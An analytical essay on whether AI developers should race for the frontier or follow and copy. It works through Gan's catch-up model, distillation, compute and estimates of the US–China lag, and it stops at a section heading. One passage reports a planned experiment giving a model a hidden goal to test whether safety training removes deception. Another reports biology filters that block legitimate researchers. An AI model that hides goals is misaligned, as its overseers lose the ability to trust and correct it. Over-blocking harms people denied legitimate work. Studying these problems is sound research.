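Investors have bet heavily on racing to be first. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. That would pay for about 1,800 pre-training runs like Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, at about $44 million each. In September, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic has also agreed to deals for $500 billion of compute. Chinese laboratories, with a small fraction of the leaders' revenue, cannot spend on this scale.

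A sensible customer might pay ten times as much for a slightly better model. Suppose that a company pays an employee $200 to fix the work each time a model fails at a task.

| Task | Model | Price per attempt | Success rate | Average cost of failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Frontier | $10 | 80% | $40 | $50 |
| Hard | Cheaper | $1 | 50% | $100 | $101 |
| Easy | Frontier | $10 | 98% | $4 | $14 |
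| Easy | Cheaper | $1 | 96% | $8 | $9 |

On the hard task the expensive model halves the company's costs, but on the easy task the extra $9 saves only $4. The company could reasonably use both. As followers improve, tasks that were hard become easy for their models too, and the leader loses its premium on them. It can keep charging more only by finding harder tasks that customers will pay for.

Amodei has given some evidence that a short lead is valuable. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he wrote that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyber-attacks. He wrote that immediate release would have been "much more economically rational" and that the delay probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. He was defending Anthropic's record and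 had reason to stress the sacrifice, but his reasoning makes sense only if a few months at the frontier are valuable.

Cheaper models are nevertheless taking some of the market. Chinese open-weight models are nearly as powerful as American ones and cost users a fraction as much, according to the Straits Times' report on Bessent. Soha's *Mỹ ‘sẽ không còn tương lai’ nếu thua Trung Quốc* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as gradually entering the American market. Bessent told Congress in September that the United States needed more open-source models of its own to compete, according to Revell's *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026). Anthropic replies that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed frontier ones. Both can be true if businesses keep the expensive models for their hardest work.

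Arbel and Tokson doubt that any leader can keep its customers for long. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, which protects the first company to grow large. This effect is weak for AI models, so users can switch when a rival offers something better or cheaper. Users also care about speed, style and reliability. Chinese laboratories have had to become efficient because they are short of chips.

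This makes a valuation of $1.5 trillion precarious. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs a handful of firms to keep their hold on the market unless its revenue keeps growing at its extraordinary rate. A leader that has committed to huge purchases of compute may have to keep racing just to pay for them.

### Setting the rules and the terms of access

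Whoever leads may also decide how everyone else uses the technology. On its website *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, the US government predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) Anthropic similarly thinks that the countries that build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for developing and using it, and that these countries should be democracies.

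American companies are already writing some of these rules. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Most of the one-page document states what the companies believe they should do. Their one firm promise is to meet regularly "to establish standards and best practices", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Neither Microsoft nor any foreign developer signed. But Meta and xAI are behind the leaders and Nvidia mainly sells chips, so a company did not have to be at the frontier to join.

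Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model with weak safeguards. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see its proposals as a bill. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the federal standard was too weak to justify overriding the states. Some congressional offices now have a bill written by a leading developer and may have nothing comparable from a follower.

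Leaders also choose who can use their models. Between February and June, only selected partners could use Anthropic's Mythos-class models. In September, according to La Razón, the company disclosed that it had not shared its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security agencies outside the United States. It also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even those operating through other countries. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of using the campaign against distillation as a pretext for an industrial monopoly.

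This is a strong argument against relying on foreign models, as Europe would if it followed the second-mover plan. A government that had expected to buy the best cyber-defence model would have been unable to. A follower with its own models is less exposed because, although it loses access to the leader's newest model, nobody can withdraw the models it has built or the open-weight ones it has downloaded.

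The argument also favours wide adoption at least as much as capability. The US government's prediction is about the largest ecosystem, which may not have the best model. David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, has described winning as the world running on American technology, according to Transformer. Anthropic ranks capability first but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad. A follower whose free models spread worldwide could therefore have more influence over standards than a leader that shares its best model with only a few partners.

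### Careful developers at the frontier

The safety argument is that somebody will build the most capable AI, so it should be someone careful. Anthropic has argued this since its early years. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described how Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger planned to study deception. He would give a version of Claude one goal that it admitted to users and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He would then apply standard safety training and see whether the hidden goal survived.

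His colleague Jared Kaplan suggested that training might remove simple deception just because it is inefficient. But that would reveal little about sophisticated deception, which only a more capable model could attempt. Researchers who work with weaker models might therefore miss the problems that matter most. This is a good reason to give safety researchers access to the strongest models, but a weaker reason for a safety-minded company to build them, since a leader could also give outsiders access.

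Amodei's larger claim is that Anthropic can influence the rest of the industry through a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for others. In his October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, he wrote that this is "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. He pointed to costly choices such as holding back Mythos, refusing Chinese customers and supporting California's AI safety law, SB 53.

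One of his examples also weakens his argument. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that they block legitimate biologists, and he wrote that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising their looser limits. Those competitors exploited Anthropic's caution instead of copying it. SB 53 is better evidence of influence, because rivals must obey a law whether or not they admire the company that supported it.

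The sharpest public criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The signatories included the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible.

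The organisers mostly cited a gap between Anthropic's words and its conduct. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists their charges that Anthropic presented self-improvement to investors as a competitive advantage, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and lobbied to weaken safety bills. Mint reported that the company's share prospectus described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next.

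These charges undermine the claim that a careful company stays careful once it leads. If commercial pressure erodes the promises that set the company apart, being at the frontier brings less of the benefit that justified racing to get there. The charges don't refute the claim that safety research needs frontier models, and Verdon's support suggests that the signatories would disagree about what a safe company should do instead.

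Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, takes the safety argument more seriously in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), published under his online name, So8res. He is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to build it more safely than your competitors. But he insists that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to force the choice.

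Anthropic did not immediately comment on the statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Amodei had already answered much of the criticism in his reply to Calvin. He defended the weaker pause policy as necessary for flexibility and accepted that the company could have handled some things better, including its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". A week after the statement, he acknowledged that "we may want limits" on AI that improves itself but did not say where to set them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

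### Whether AI is a race at all

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, argue that the word "race" is misleading. AI has no endpoint like the Moon landing, which ended the space race. Military advantages have usually been temporary because rivals copied the weapons, and Arbel and Tokson expect AI to spread even faster. They conclude that the only lasting victory would be to conquer the other side, or to cripple or threaten it so badly that it could never compete again, and that politicians who mean this should say so.

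They recognise that some leads last. A few companies and countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, because their rivals lack the factories and practical know-how. AI chips are made with these machines, so the American lead in compute may last longer than any lead in models. They also accept that AI able to improve itself could produce a lasting lead, although they expect diminishing returns.

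*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Chess champions may compete hard, but they have chosen the wrong strategy if the only prizes are for checkers. Grace compares AI developers to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can. Because the horses may contain either treasure or enemy soldiers, a city has no reason to want the biggest one just because its neighbour is pulling one in.

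An invented game makes the difference precise. Two developers, A and B, each choose to hurry or to be careful. Winning is worth 100 points. If they go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one hurries, it wins. The chance of a disaster is 5 percent when both are careful, and each developer that hurries adds 10 percentage points. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and both developers lose the same number of points.

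| Choices | A's average result if a disaster costs 100 | A's average result if a disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 42.5 | −2.5 |
| Only A hurries | 70 | −65 |
| Only B hurries | −15 | −150 |
| Both hurry | 12.5 | −212.5 |

If a disaster means a loss of 100, A does better by hurrying whatever B does. This is a true race, even though both would do better if both were careful. If a disaster means a loss of 1,000, A does better by being careful whatever B does, so hurrying is a mistake even for a developer that cares only about itself. With these probabilities, hurrying is the better choice only when a disaster is less than 3.75 times as bad as winning is good.

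Arbel and Tokson's argument implies a smaller prize and Grace's a greater danger, and either can be enough to make hurrying a mistake. Supporters of racing can answer that the game leaves out the harm of losing. If A also loses more than about 132 points when B wins, hurrying is again the better choice, even when a disaster takes away 1,000. Bessent, in warning that nothing else would matter, is in effect claiming that the loss would be at least that large.

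Companies have had reasons to exaggerate the danger of falling behind. Transformer recounts a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company could not keep up without billions in public money. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Such warnings may also help create the race they describe. When the American government announced in 2025 that it was racing for global dominance, a participant at a Shanghai conference complained that this made it much harder for people in China to argue for safety measures.

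Even without a finish line, a country can still lose the race. Bauschard, who is sceptical about most of the strategic argument, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, because it needs defences against whatever China builds. This is a reason to stay close to the frontier, which a fast follower can also do.

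## A model of catching up, and the follower's choice

A follower progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader. Gan combines the two in a short model, with one formula for how far behind a follower ends up and another for how long it needs to catch up with a leader that stops. Adding a few quantities for money and risk to the model also helps to show when a follower gains by waiting.

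### How far behind a follower settles

Call the capability gap G. In Gan's model, the ability that the follower gains each month is

a + δG

The first term, a, is what the follower's own research adds. The second is diffusion, which closes a fraction δ (delta) of the gap each month, so a follower that is further behind has more to learn and learns faster. Economists have used this idea for decades. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) traces it to a 1966 paper by Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps.

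The leader gains ν (the Greek letter nu) each month, so the gap changes by ν − a − δG. Suppose the leader gains 10 points a month, while the follower gains 2 points by itself and closes a tenth of the gap. When the gap is 20 points, the follower gains 2 + 2 = 4 points a month and falls further behind. When the gap is 80 points, the follower gains 2 + 8 = 10 points, the same as the leader, and the gap stops growing. In general the gap comes to rest where a + δG equals ν, which means at

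G* = (ν − a)/δ

The leader covers that distance in G*/ν months, so the lag at rest is

L = (1 − a/ν)/δ

In the example the lag is 8 months. While δ stays the same, the lag at rest cannot exceed 1/δ, here 10 months, because 1 − a/ν cannot be more than 1. A faster leader can widen the gap G* without limit, but not the lag. If the follower's own research advances faster than the leader, G* is negative and the follower overtakes.

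### Catching a leader that stops

If the leader stops, the follower keeps closing a fraction δ of the gap each month, but the gap is now shrinking, so it learns less and less. Its speed therefore falls at the rate δ, from a + δG when the leader stops to a when it draws level. The time this takes is

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, the follower's speed falls from 10 points a month to 2, which takes ln(5)/0.1, or about 16 months. That is twice the lag.

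The lag is shorter because the leader covered the same distance at full speed, while the follower covers the last stretch almost entirely through its own slow research.

### Putting numbers into the model

Gan takes his inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. The group judged that the United States was 4 to 8 months ahead of China and that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. Gan uses a lag of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12 months.

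The ratio of catch-up time to lag depends only on δG/a, the progress the follower borrows divided by the progress it makes itself. A ratio of 2 requires δG/a to be about 3.9, which means the follower borrows about 80 percent of its progress. The catch-up formula then gives a δ of about 13 percent a month.

The table follows this follower after the leader stops. It measures the gap in months of the leader's progress at its old speed.

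| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Follower's speed, as a share of the leader's old speed | Share of follower's progress that it borrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% | 0% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first half of the year. When it catches up, it is progressing at a fifth of the leader's old speed, and if it went ahead, it would have nobody to learn from.

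Gan's formulas also show how the lag responds when something changes while the leader keeps going. The figures below apply them to assumed scenarios, so they illustrate how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

| Change | Lag at rest | Gap at rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months | 6.0 |
| Leader doubles its speed | 6.8 months | 13.5 |
| Diffusion halves | 12.0 months | 12.0 |
| Follower stops its own research | 7.5 months | 7.5 |
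| Diffusion stops | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When the leader doubles its speed, the lag grows by less than a month but the gap becomes about 2.25 times as large. Halving diffusion lengthens the lag much more, but slowly, and after a year the lag would have reached only about 9.3 months. With no diffusion, the follower would fall another 0.8 months behind every month and be almost 16 months behind after a year.

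The result is even odder if the leader accelerates steadily. If the leader's speed and the follower's own research both double every six months, then with the same δ the lag shrinks to about four months, because the leader made most of its recent progress in the last few months. Meanwhile, the gap in ability doubles every six months. A follower can therefore seem to be catching up when the lag is measured in time, while falling further behind in ability.

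### How far to trust the 80 percent

The 80 percent figure depends heavily on the inputs. Gan calculates the share for the full range of lags the forecasters gave, keeping the catch-up time at 12 months. The last two columns extend his calculation.

| Lag now | Share of progress the follower borrows | Longest possible lag | Lag if the leader doubles its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 4.3 months | 4.1 months |
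| 6 months | 80% | 7.5 months | 6.8 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 13.7 months | 10.9 months |

If the lag is 4 months, the leader cannot pull away from the follower by going faster, but if it is 8 months, doubling the leader's speed adds almost three months to the lag. A small disagreement about the present lag therefore leads to a large disagreement about the future lag.

The one-year catch-up time is also partly a restatement of the conclusion. The AI Futures Project expected China to need a year because it thought much of China's progress came from distilling American models and using algorithms Americans had discovered. Gan turns this belief into a percentage, but he notes that the figure is implied by his model and that nobody has measured it.

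Gan's fuller model gives a way to check this. In it, compute doubles every six months and better AI models speed up research, so both sides accelerate. The follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and at first gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. At the same level of ability, its own research is about an eighth as fast as the leader's. In the model, a follower with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would do research at that speed.

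80,000 Hours estimates that China has about 6 percent of America's AI compute, or a sixteenth. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so China should do research at a quarter of America's speed if both spend a similar share of their compute on it. That is twice as fast as Gan's follower. If the follower's own research supplied 40 percent of its progress instead of 20, a six-month lag would imply a catch-up time of about nine months. A leader that stopped would then be caught sooner than Gan's figures suggest.

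Epoch AI also guesses that training on a stronger model's answers lets a developer with a tenth of the compute make up much of the difference, but not all of it. It adds that even a company that knew at once how to reproduce a new model might need three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. Gan's formula leaves out this delay and has diffusion act immediately, so a follower that learns fast enough can trail by a few days.

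Leaders also learn from followers. Epoch AI notes that the big companies still follow academic papers and can copy weaker rivals, especially those that publish their models. Gan counts only what the follower learns, so his model leaves out the speed the leader gains from followers.

### If copying gets harder with distance

Gan's most important assumption is that a follower learns in proportion to its gap with the leader, however large the gap becomes. A follower a hundred times as far behind learns a hundred times as fast. This is why a follower's lag can never exceed 1/δ.

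Benhabib and Spiegel compare this with a version in which a follower that falls too far behind finds the leader's technology harder to adopt, because it may lack the equipment or skills to use it. In that version, copying is fastest when the gap is moderate, and it can add only a limited amount to the follower's growth.

Suppose a follower improves by 2 percent a month on its own, and copying can add at most 10 percentage points. If the leader improves by 10 percent a month, the follower settles at a fifth of the leader's level, where copying adds 8 points. If the leader speeds up to 15 percent, the follower can improve by at most 12 percent a month and keeps falling further behind. If copying had no limit, with the other numbers unchanged, the leader's speedup would only lower the follower from 56 percent of the leader's level to 43 percent.

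Benhabib and Spiegel tested both versions on the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the version with a limit fitted the data better. They estimated that in 1960 a country's people needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling for its productivity to grow as fast as America's. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. In 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were below that year's threshold.

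The threshold was low, and most countries cleared it, so the study is not evidence that falling behind forever is common. But AI laboratories have stayed close to one another so far, and nobody knows what their threshold would be. It would probably depend on compute and skilled researchers instead of schooling. A follower that saved money by cutting its own research might then lower both a and δ, making the table's figure of 7.5 months far too optimistic.

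### When waiting pays

The lag is only one of the things a follower has to weigh. The rest of the decision is not part of Gan's paper, but a simple comparison captures it. Waiting pays if

(1 − c)C > vL + pW

The left side is the money saved. C is what the leader spends to reach a level of ability, and c is the fraction of that cost a copier pays. The right side is what the follower loses by being late. L is the lag in months, and v (the letter v, not Gan's ν) is what a month at the frontier is worth to the follower. W is the size of a permanent loss, such as being shut out of the market or dominated by a rival, and p is how much waiting adds to the chance of that loss.

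Denain and Wu's estimates of how much research compute goes into final training runs give a rough idea of c. The estimates imply that for every dollar of final training, OpenAI spends about $10.40 on research compute, MiniMax $4.40 and Z.ai $8.10. If a copier's final run costs as much as the leader's and the copier saves only on experiments, dividing the copier's figure by OpenAI's puts c at about 0.4 for MiniMax and 0.8 for Z.ai. The average of 0.65 that Mansfield found in older industries falls between the two.

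The lower figure is less certain. Much of MiniMax's final training went into a family of video models, and excluding them cuts the share of its research compute used for final runs by almost half, to about the same as Z.ai's. Denain and Wu think this correction is too large, because they could not also exclude the experiments for those models.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to stay at the frontier for a year or to wait and copy. The leader spends $4 billion, close to the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on training its models in 2025. The copier pays 40 percent of that, arrives six months late and loses $200 million for each month it is late. W is $150 billion, a tenth of Anthropic's value when it listed its shares.

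| | No added risk of permanent loss | 1 percent added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from copying | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Cost of being six months late | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Average cost of permanent loss | $0 | $1.5 billion |
| Better choice | Wait, by $1.2 billion | Stay at the frontier, by $0.3 billion |

The decision changes when p passes 0.8 percent. With Mansfield's average cost of 0.65, the saving shrinks to $1.4 billion and the decision changes at about 0.13 percent. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event to within a fraction of a percent, so if W is large, a careful estimate of what copying saves cannot settle the question. It can if W is small. With a W of $5 billion, for example, waiting would be the better choice unless it added more than 24 percentage points to the chance of a permanent loss.

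The same example shows how Gan's formula affects the decision. If the leader halves diffusion, the lag doubles to 12 months and the cost of being late rises to $2.4 billion, which cancels the whole saving even with no risk of permanent loss. If the leader doubles its speed instead, the lag rises only to 6.8 months, and waiting still seems to save about $1 billion overall. But customers pay for the difference in ability. If the value of a month at the frontier grows in proportion to the gap, that value rises from $200 million to about $450 million, and waiting costs about $0.65 billion more than it saves.

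### What the two sides disagree about

Advocates of waiting mostly argue about c and v. Suleyman said that copying was cheaper and that a few months' delay did Microsoft little harm. The European proposal goes further with a prediction that most of the profit will go to firms that use AI, which would make v close to zero for a continent that uses it well.

The evidence on v is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably did not recover the cost of developing GPT-5 during the model's four months on the market, which suggests that a few months with a leading model bring in less than the model costs to develop. But it adds that such a model attracts customers and investors, and that the research behind it helps with the next one. Much of v is therefore the expected payoff from later models, which is hard to separate from the fear of falling behind permanently.

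The strategic argument for racing depends on p and W. When Bessent warns that nothing else would matter, he is claiming that W is enormous. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the case for giving up regulation to win the race, disputes p instead. It argues that this case relies on turning an early lead into a lasting geopolitical edge, and that rapid gains in computing efficiency make such a lead less secure. Arbel and Tokson also expect leads to be temporary, so they would put p near zero except for AI that can improve itself.

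The follower's choice depends on how much waiting adds to the chance of a loss. A small country might suffer terribly if another power came to dominate AI, so its W is huge. But if it could never have built a frontier model, racing would not protect it, and its p is almost zero. China and Microsoft have a real chance of leading, so the same fear gives them a much better reason to spend.

Anthropic urges the United States not to make it easier for China to catch up. In the model's terms, it wants chip controls to lower a, the follower's own research, and measures against distillation to lower δ, diffusion from the leader. By Gan's formula, cutting either by 10 percent today would add about 0.6 months to the time China needs to catch an American industry that stopped advancing. The two policies differ much more if the American industry keeps advancing. Halving the follower's own research then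 raises its lag from 6 months to only 6.8, while halving diffusion raises it to 12. Chip controls may matter more than this suggests, because a follower needs chips to copy as well as to invent.

This comparison treats the leader's behaviour as fixed, although a leader may hide its models or lower its prices if it expects to be copied. It also counts only the follower's gains and losses, so it cannot show whether waiting is safe for the world.

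## How far behind followers are, and what keeps them that close

Gan's model gives very different results for a lag of four months and a lag of eight. Estimates of the actual lag from 2026 range from under two months to nine. Nearly all of them compare Chinese or open-weight models with the best American ones.

### What the measurements show

Epoch AI has one of the longest records. To build its Capabilities Index, it assumes that each model has a single underlying level of ability, and that tests differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. It then estimates the values that best predict the models' actual scores. A model can therefore appear on the index without taking every test, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each test counts.

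On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

Part of that range comes from the timing of releases. Alibaba's best reasoning model scored about 145 in July 2025, and so did the models that Moonshot and DeepSeek released in November and December. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April. The best Chinese score hardly moved between July and December, so the Chinese lag grew by about four months. Over the same period, the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. A backward-looking lag grows by a month for each month the followers release nothing better, then drops suddenly when they do.

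The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, tracks open-weight models instead of Chinese ones, although the two groups overlap heavily. It put them four to seven months behind in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. An August 2026 policy report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, put Chinese and open-weight models about eight months behind. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* puts China six to eight months behind after the release of Kimi K3.

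Reports from the autumn differ on whether the gap is narrowing. In October the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by 3 percent on benchmark scores, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to Mint. A month later, Tom's Hardware reported a forecast that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and to the reasoning of American models. The same article cited an Epoch AI comparison that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

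| Source | Date | Followers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese models | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Most of 2025 | Open-weight models | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 to 7 months |
| IFP | August 2026 | Chinese and open-weight models | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | Chinese models | Scores 3 percent lower |
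| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Chinese models | Up to 9 months (forecast) |

### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tests can change the measured lag by several months. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. Tasks for AI agents and short programming problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, so scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness, which is worth measuring but differs from general ability.

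Developers' own comparisons are more selective. Moonshot published results from 35 tests, and Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. None of the 35 covered cyber-attacks, biology or very long documents, and none seriously tested mathematics. Z.ai likewise announced that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws in code, against 83.8 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* points out that Mythos was still well ahead on other measures.

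Chinese models do best at coding because developers can check code automatically by running it. A follower can take code from a stronger model, test it and train on whatever passes. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies seem to have copied most heavily in coding. This helps explain why Kimi K3 did so much better in coding than in mathematics.

A percentage gap between benchmark scores can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the leader was improving. On LiveBench, which Bloomberg Intelligence drew on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. DeepSeek's model scored about 3 percent lower, but it also lost 14 percent more points (18.9 against 16.6). The 2.3-point gap would be worth a little over two months if the leader had been gaining a point a month, but almost eight if it had been gaining 0.3 points a month, as might happen on a test with little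 room left for improvement.

Percentage gaps mean even less on a scale with an arbitrary zero, such as Arena's, which rates models by asking people to choose between two answers. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models on Arena shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. If the top model's rating is 1,500, then 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and the usual rating formula implies that people would prefer the American model about 56 times out of 100. A gap that small on Arena can accompany larger gaps on other tests. Epoch AI reports the same 56 percent for GPT-5 against GPT-5 mini, a much smaller model that does quite a bit worse on some of them.

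A change to an index can also be mistaken for a change in the models. In November the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the best American one on the Artificial Analysis index, a far wider gap than in July. Some of the widening came from a recent revision of the index, which added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

All of these figures use models' release dates. ChinaTalk adds two months for unreleased models, a personal estimate based on the assumption that American companies often hold their strongest models back for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. If both sides waited equally long, no correction would be needed.

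The size of the correction depends on the model. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, selected partners got it on 7 April, and the public got a similar model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. A follower's lag is therefore about three and a half months shorter if measured from June rather than February.

In July, scaling01 suspected that Kimi K3 looked close only because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back finished, stronger models while the law on releasing them was uncertain. The wide gap in November, after Anthropic had released newer models, is consistent with this, although the revised index makes it hard to be sure.

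The best-supported estimate of the lag in general ability is six to eight months, measured by public release. The lag behind what the leading companies have internally is probably longer by a month or more. The lag in coding is shorter. The overall figure is near or beyond the top of the range in Gan's table.

### How much of the position is the follower's own

A follower that is seven months behind with the leader's help would presumably be further behind without it. The Institute for Progress made the best-known attempt to measure the difference, and ChinaTalk describes how it works.

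The estimate starts from the 16-fold American advantage in compute, which holds even after counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Past experience of how ability grows with compute suggests that this should give a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each of the four doublings.

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of that lead, or half of it, based on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments in training smaller models on the answers of its R1 model. Those 6.5 months amount to two doublings, so 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the lag that Epoch AI measures.

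This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because other combinations, such as ten months for compute and three and a half for distillation, would give the same result. The figures also no longer add up after correcting for unreleased models. If the true lag is nine months and compute is worth 13, distillation recovers only four months.

The conversion from compute to months is an average, and individual models vary widely around it. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 took roughly 16 times as much compute to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 150 to its 145. xAI's Grok 4 took about 120 times as much as Kimi K2 and scored only 147. The compute figures for the American models are speculative, but no plausible correction would make Grok 4 look efficient.

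DeepSeek's experiments also leave the size of the saving uncertain. Epoch AI found that distilling R1 into smaller models reduced the pre-training compute needed by a hundredfold or more on a test of school-competition mathematics, but only severalfold on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It guesses that the saving across a broad range of skills is severalfold, which is consistent with the fourfold figure but also with twofold or eightfold.

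IFP's numbers differ between publications. In August it said the United States had about ten times as much compute and a lead of about eight months, and cited an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven more, which would make the lead about 15 months without distillation. But if each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months, a tenfold advantage should produce a lead of only about 11 months. There is also reason for caution about the industry estimate, since American companies want the government to act against distillation.

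Independent opinions vary just as much. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. ChinaTalk suspects the total help is worth more than 6.5 months, because Chinese laboratories also gain from cheaper training material, stolen secrets and news of what works.

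Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, disagrees strongly. Beren accepts that a stronger model's answers are a very efficient way to start a new model on reasoning, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* takes a middle position, arguing that copying can produce very large gains in a particular skill, but that the copying by three Chinese companies that Anthropic reported was of very mixed value.

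### Falling costs as another explanation

Followers also benefit because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, which has little to do with deliberate copying. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* calculates the rate from test scores and estimates of training compute. A weighted average gives a sixtyfold fall each year, and the median gives sixteenfold.

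A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute can train today's frontier model once the compute required has fallen sixteenfold. That takes about a year at the median rate and about eight months at the faster rate, close to the Institute for Progress's figure of 13 months and the measured lag of seven months. But the trend comes from models that developers built, including some that learned from stronger models, so it already reflects some of the benefit of distillation. Subtracting a further saving for distillation risks counting that benefit twice.

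*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Lennart Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two ways falling costs affect competition. An access effect lets more developers reach a given level of ability, and a performance effect lets every developer do more with the compute it already has. The developers with the most compute gain from both, so they can keep discovering new abilities first even while older ones spread.

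Suppose the leader has 16 units of compute, the follower has one, and better methods make each unit 16 times as effective every year. After a year, the follower's unit can do what 16 units did before, so the follower can train a much better model, the one that the leader could train a year earlier. But the leader's 16 units can now do what 256 did before, so the follower is still exactly a year behind.

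On this account, a follower that could no longer copy would settle at a longer lag, as long as it kept the same share of compute and could still use the improved methods. In Gan's model, by contrast, a follower with no diffusion at all falls further behind indefinitely. Cutting off distillation alone would still let ideas spread through papers, published models and job changes, so the outcome would probably be somewhere between the two.

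### The chips that copying requires

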